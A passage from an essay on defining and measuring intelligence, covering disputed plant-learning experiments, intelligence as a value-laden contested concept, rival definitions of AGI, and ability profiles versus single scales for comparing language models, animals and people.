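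The evidence that plants can learn by association is in doubt. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light, and grew towards the fan when no light was on. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, measuring them without knowing how each had been trained, and found no such learning. If Markel is right, there is no need to ask whether associative learning would make a pea intelligent. But such experiments can't settle whether plants should be called intelligent. Some botanists would call them intelligent anyway, because they adjust their growth to light, water and neighbours, while others think the word is misleading for anything without a nervous system.

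### Values in the definition

These disagreements may persist because "intelligent" is a compliment as well as a description. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as health does. They argue that anyone who defines such a concept must decide what is worth having, and that people lack a shared definition of intelligence because their values conflict.

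Definitions of AGI depend on decisions about which abilities count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out most of what a parent or a friend does. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, asked whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A system might pass one test and fail the other. The test people adopt affects what engineers try to build.

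In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy and art "essentially contested". Competent people argue about them endlessly because the concepts involve praise and have many parts that people weigh differently. Aguilera Briones thinks intelligence fits much of this description, but he leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, which include a shared model example that the rival parties all look back to. He predicts only that better evidence about AI systems will not end the argument about intelligence.

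That prediction seems right about the headline word, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go too far when they trace the lack of a definition to values. Psychologists who disagree about *g* may have the same values and not know what causes the correlations. Values may decide whether a test should include making coffee, but they don't decide whether a machine can make it. Stating the choice openly, as OpenAI's charter does, is more honest than presenting it as a discovery, and it lets others object to the choice without disputing the results.

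### Profiles or a single scale

If people use the word "intelligence" for different purposes, they could report a system's separate abilities and let each reader weigh them. The Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* favours a similar approach for animals. It describes an argument against treating cognition as a single package of humanlike skills, and notes that various species beat people at navigation, pattern recognition or waiting for a larger reward, results that look like oddities on a single scale with people at the top.

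The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked for many years on measures that could cover people, animals and machines, and set out much of this work in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), he, Lexin Zhou and others built profiles for 15 language models. They rated thousands of test questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, knowledge and attention. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that solved 90% of the questions at level 2 for reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4 would have a reasoning ability of 3.

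This has an advantage over factor analysis because one model's result does not depend on which other models are in the sample. The profiles were also better than statistical methods based on a question's wording at predicting whether a model would get a new question right. But the ratings follow descriptions of difficulty that people wrote. A question that demands a lot of a person might demand little of a machine, so the scales may still lack measurement invariance for comparing the two.

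Some profiles are easy to compare. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's areas, so it ranks higher whatever weights one chooses, as long as no ability counts against a system. Comparing GPT-5 with a ten-year-old is harder. The child would do much worse on knowledge and mathematics but much better on forming new memories, and probably better on vision. To say which is more intelligent overall, one has to decide how many points of mathematics are worth one of memory.

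People often need an overall comparison. A company may have to choose one system to buy, and a biologist may want to know whether larger brains go with greater ability across a hundred species. A single scale is reasonable in such cases if its weights suit the purpose and the profile is published beside it, so that others can try different weights. The company might base its weights on how its staff spend their day. It is much harder to choose weights for comparing a crow, a language model and a slime mould, and a profile doesn't require any.
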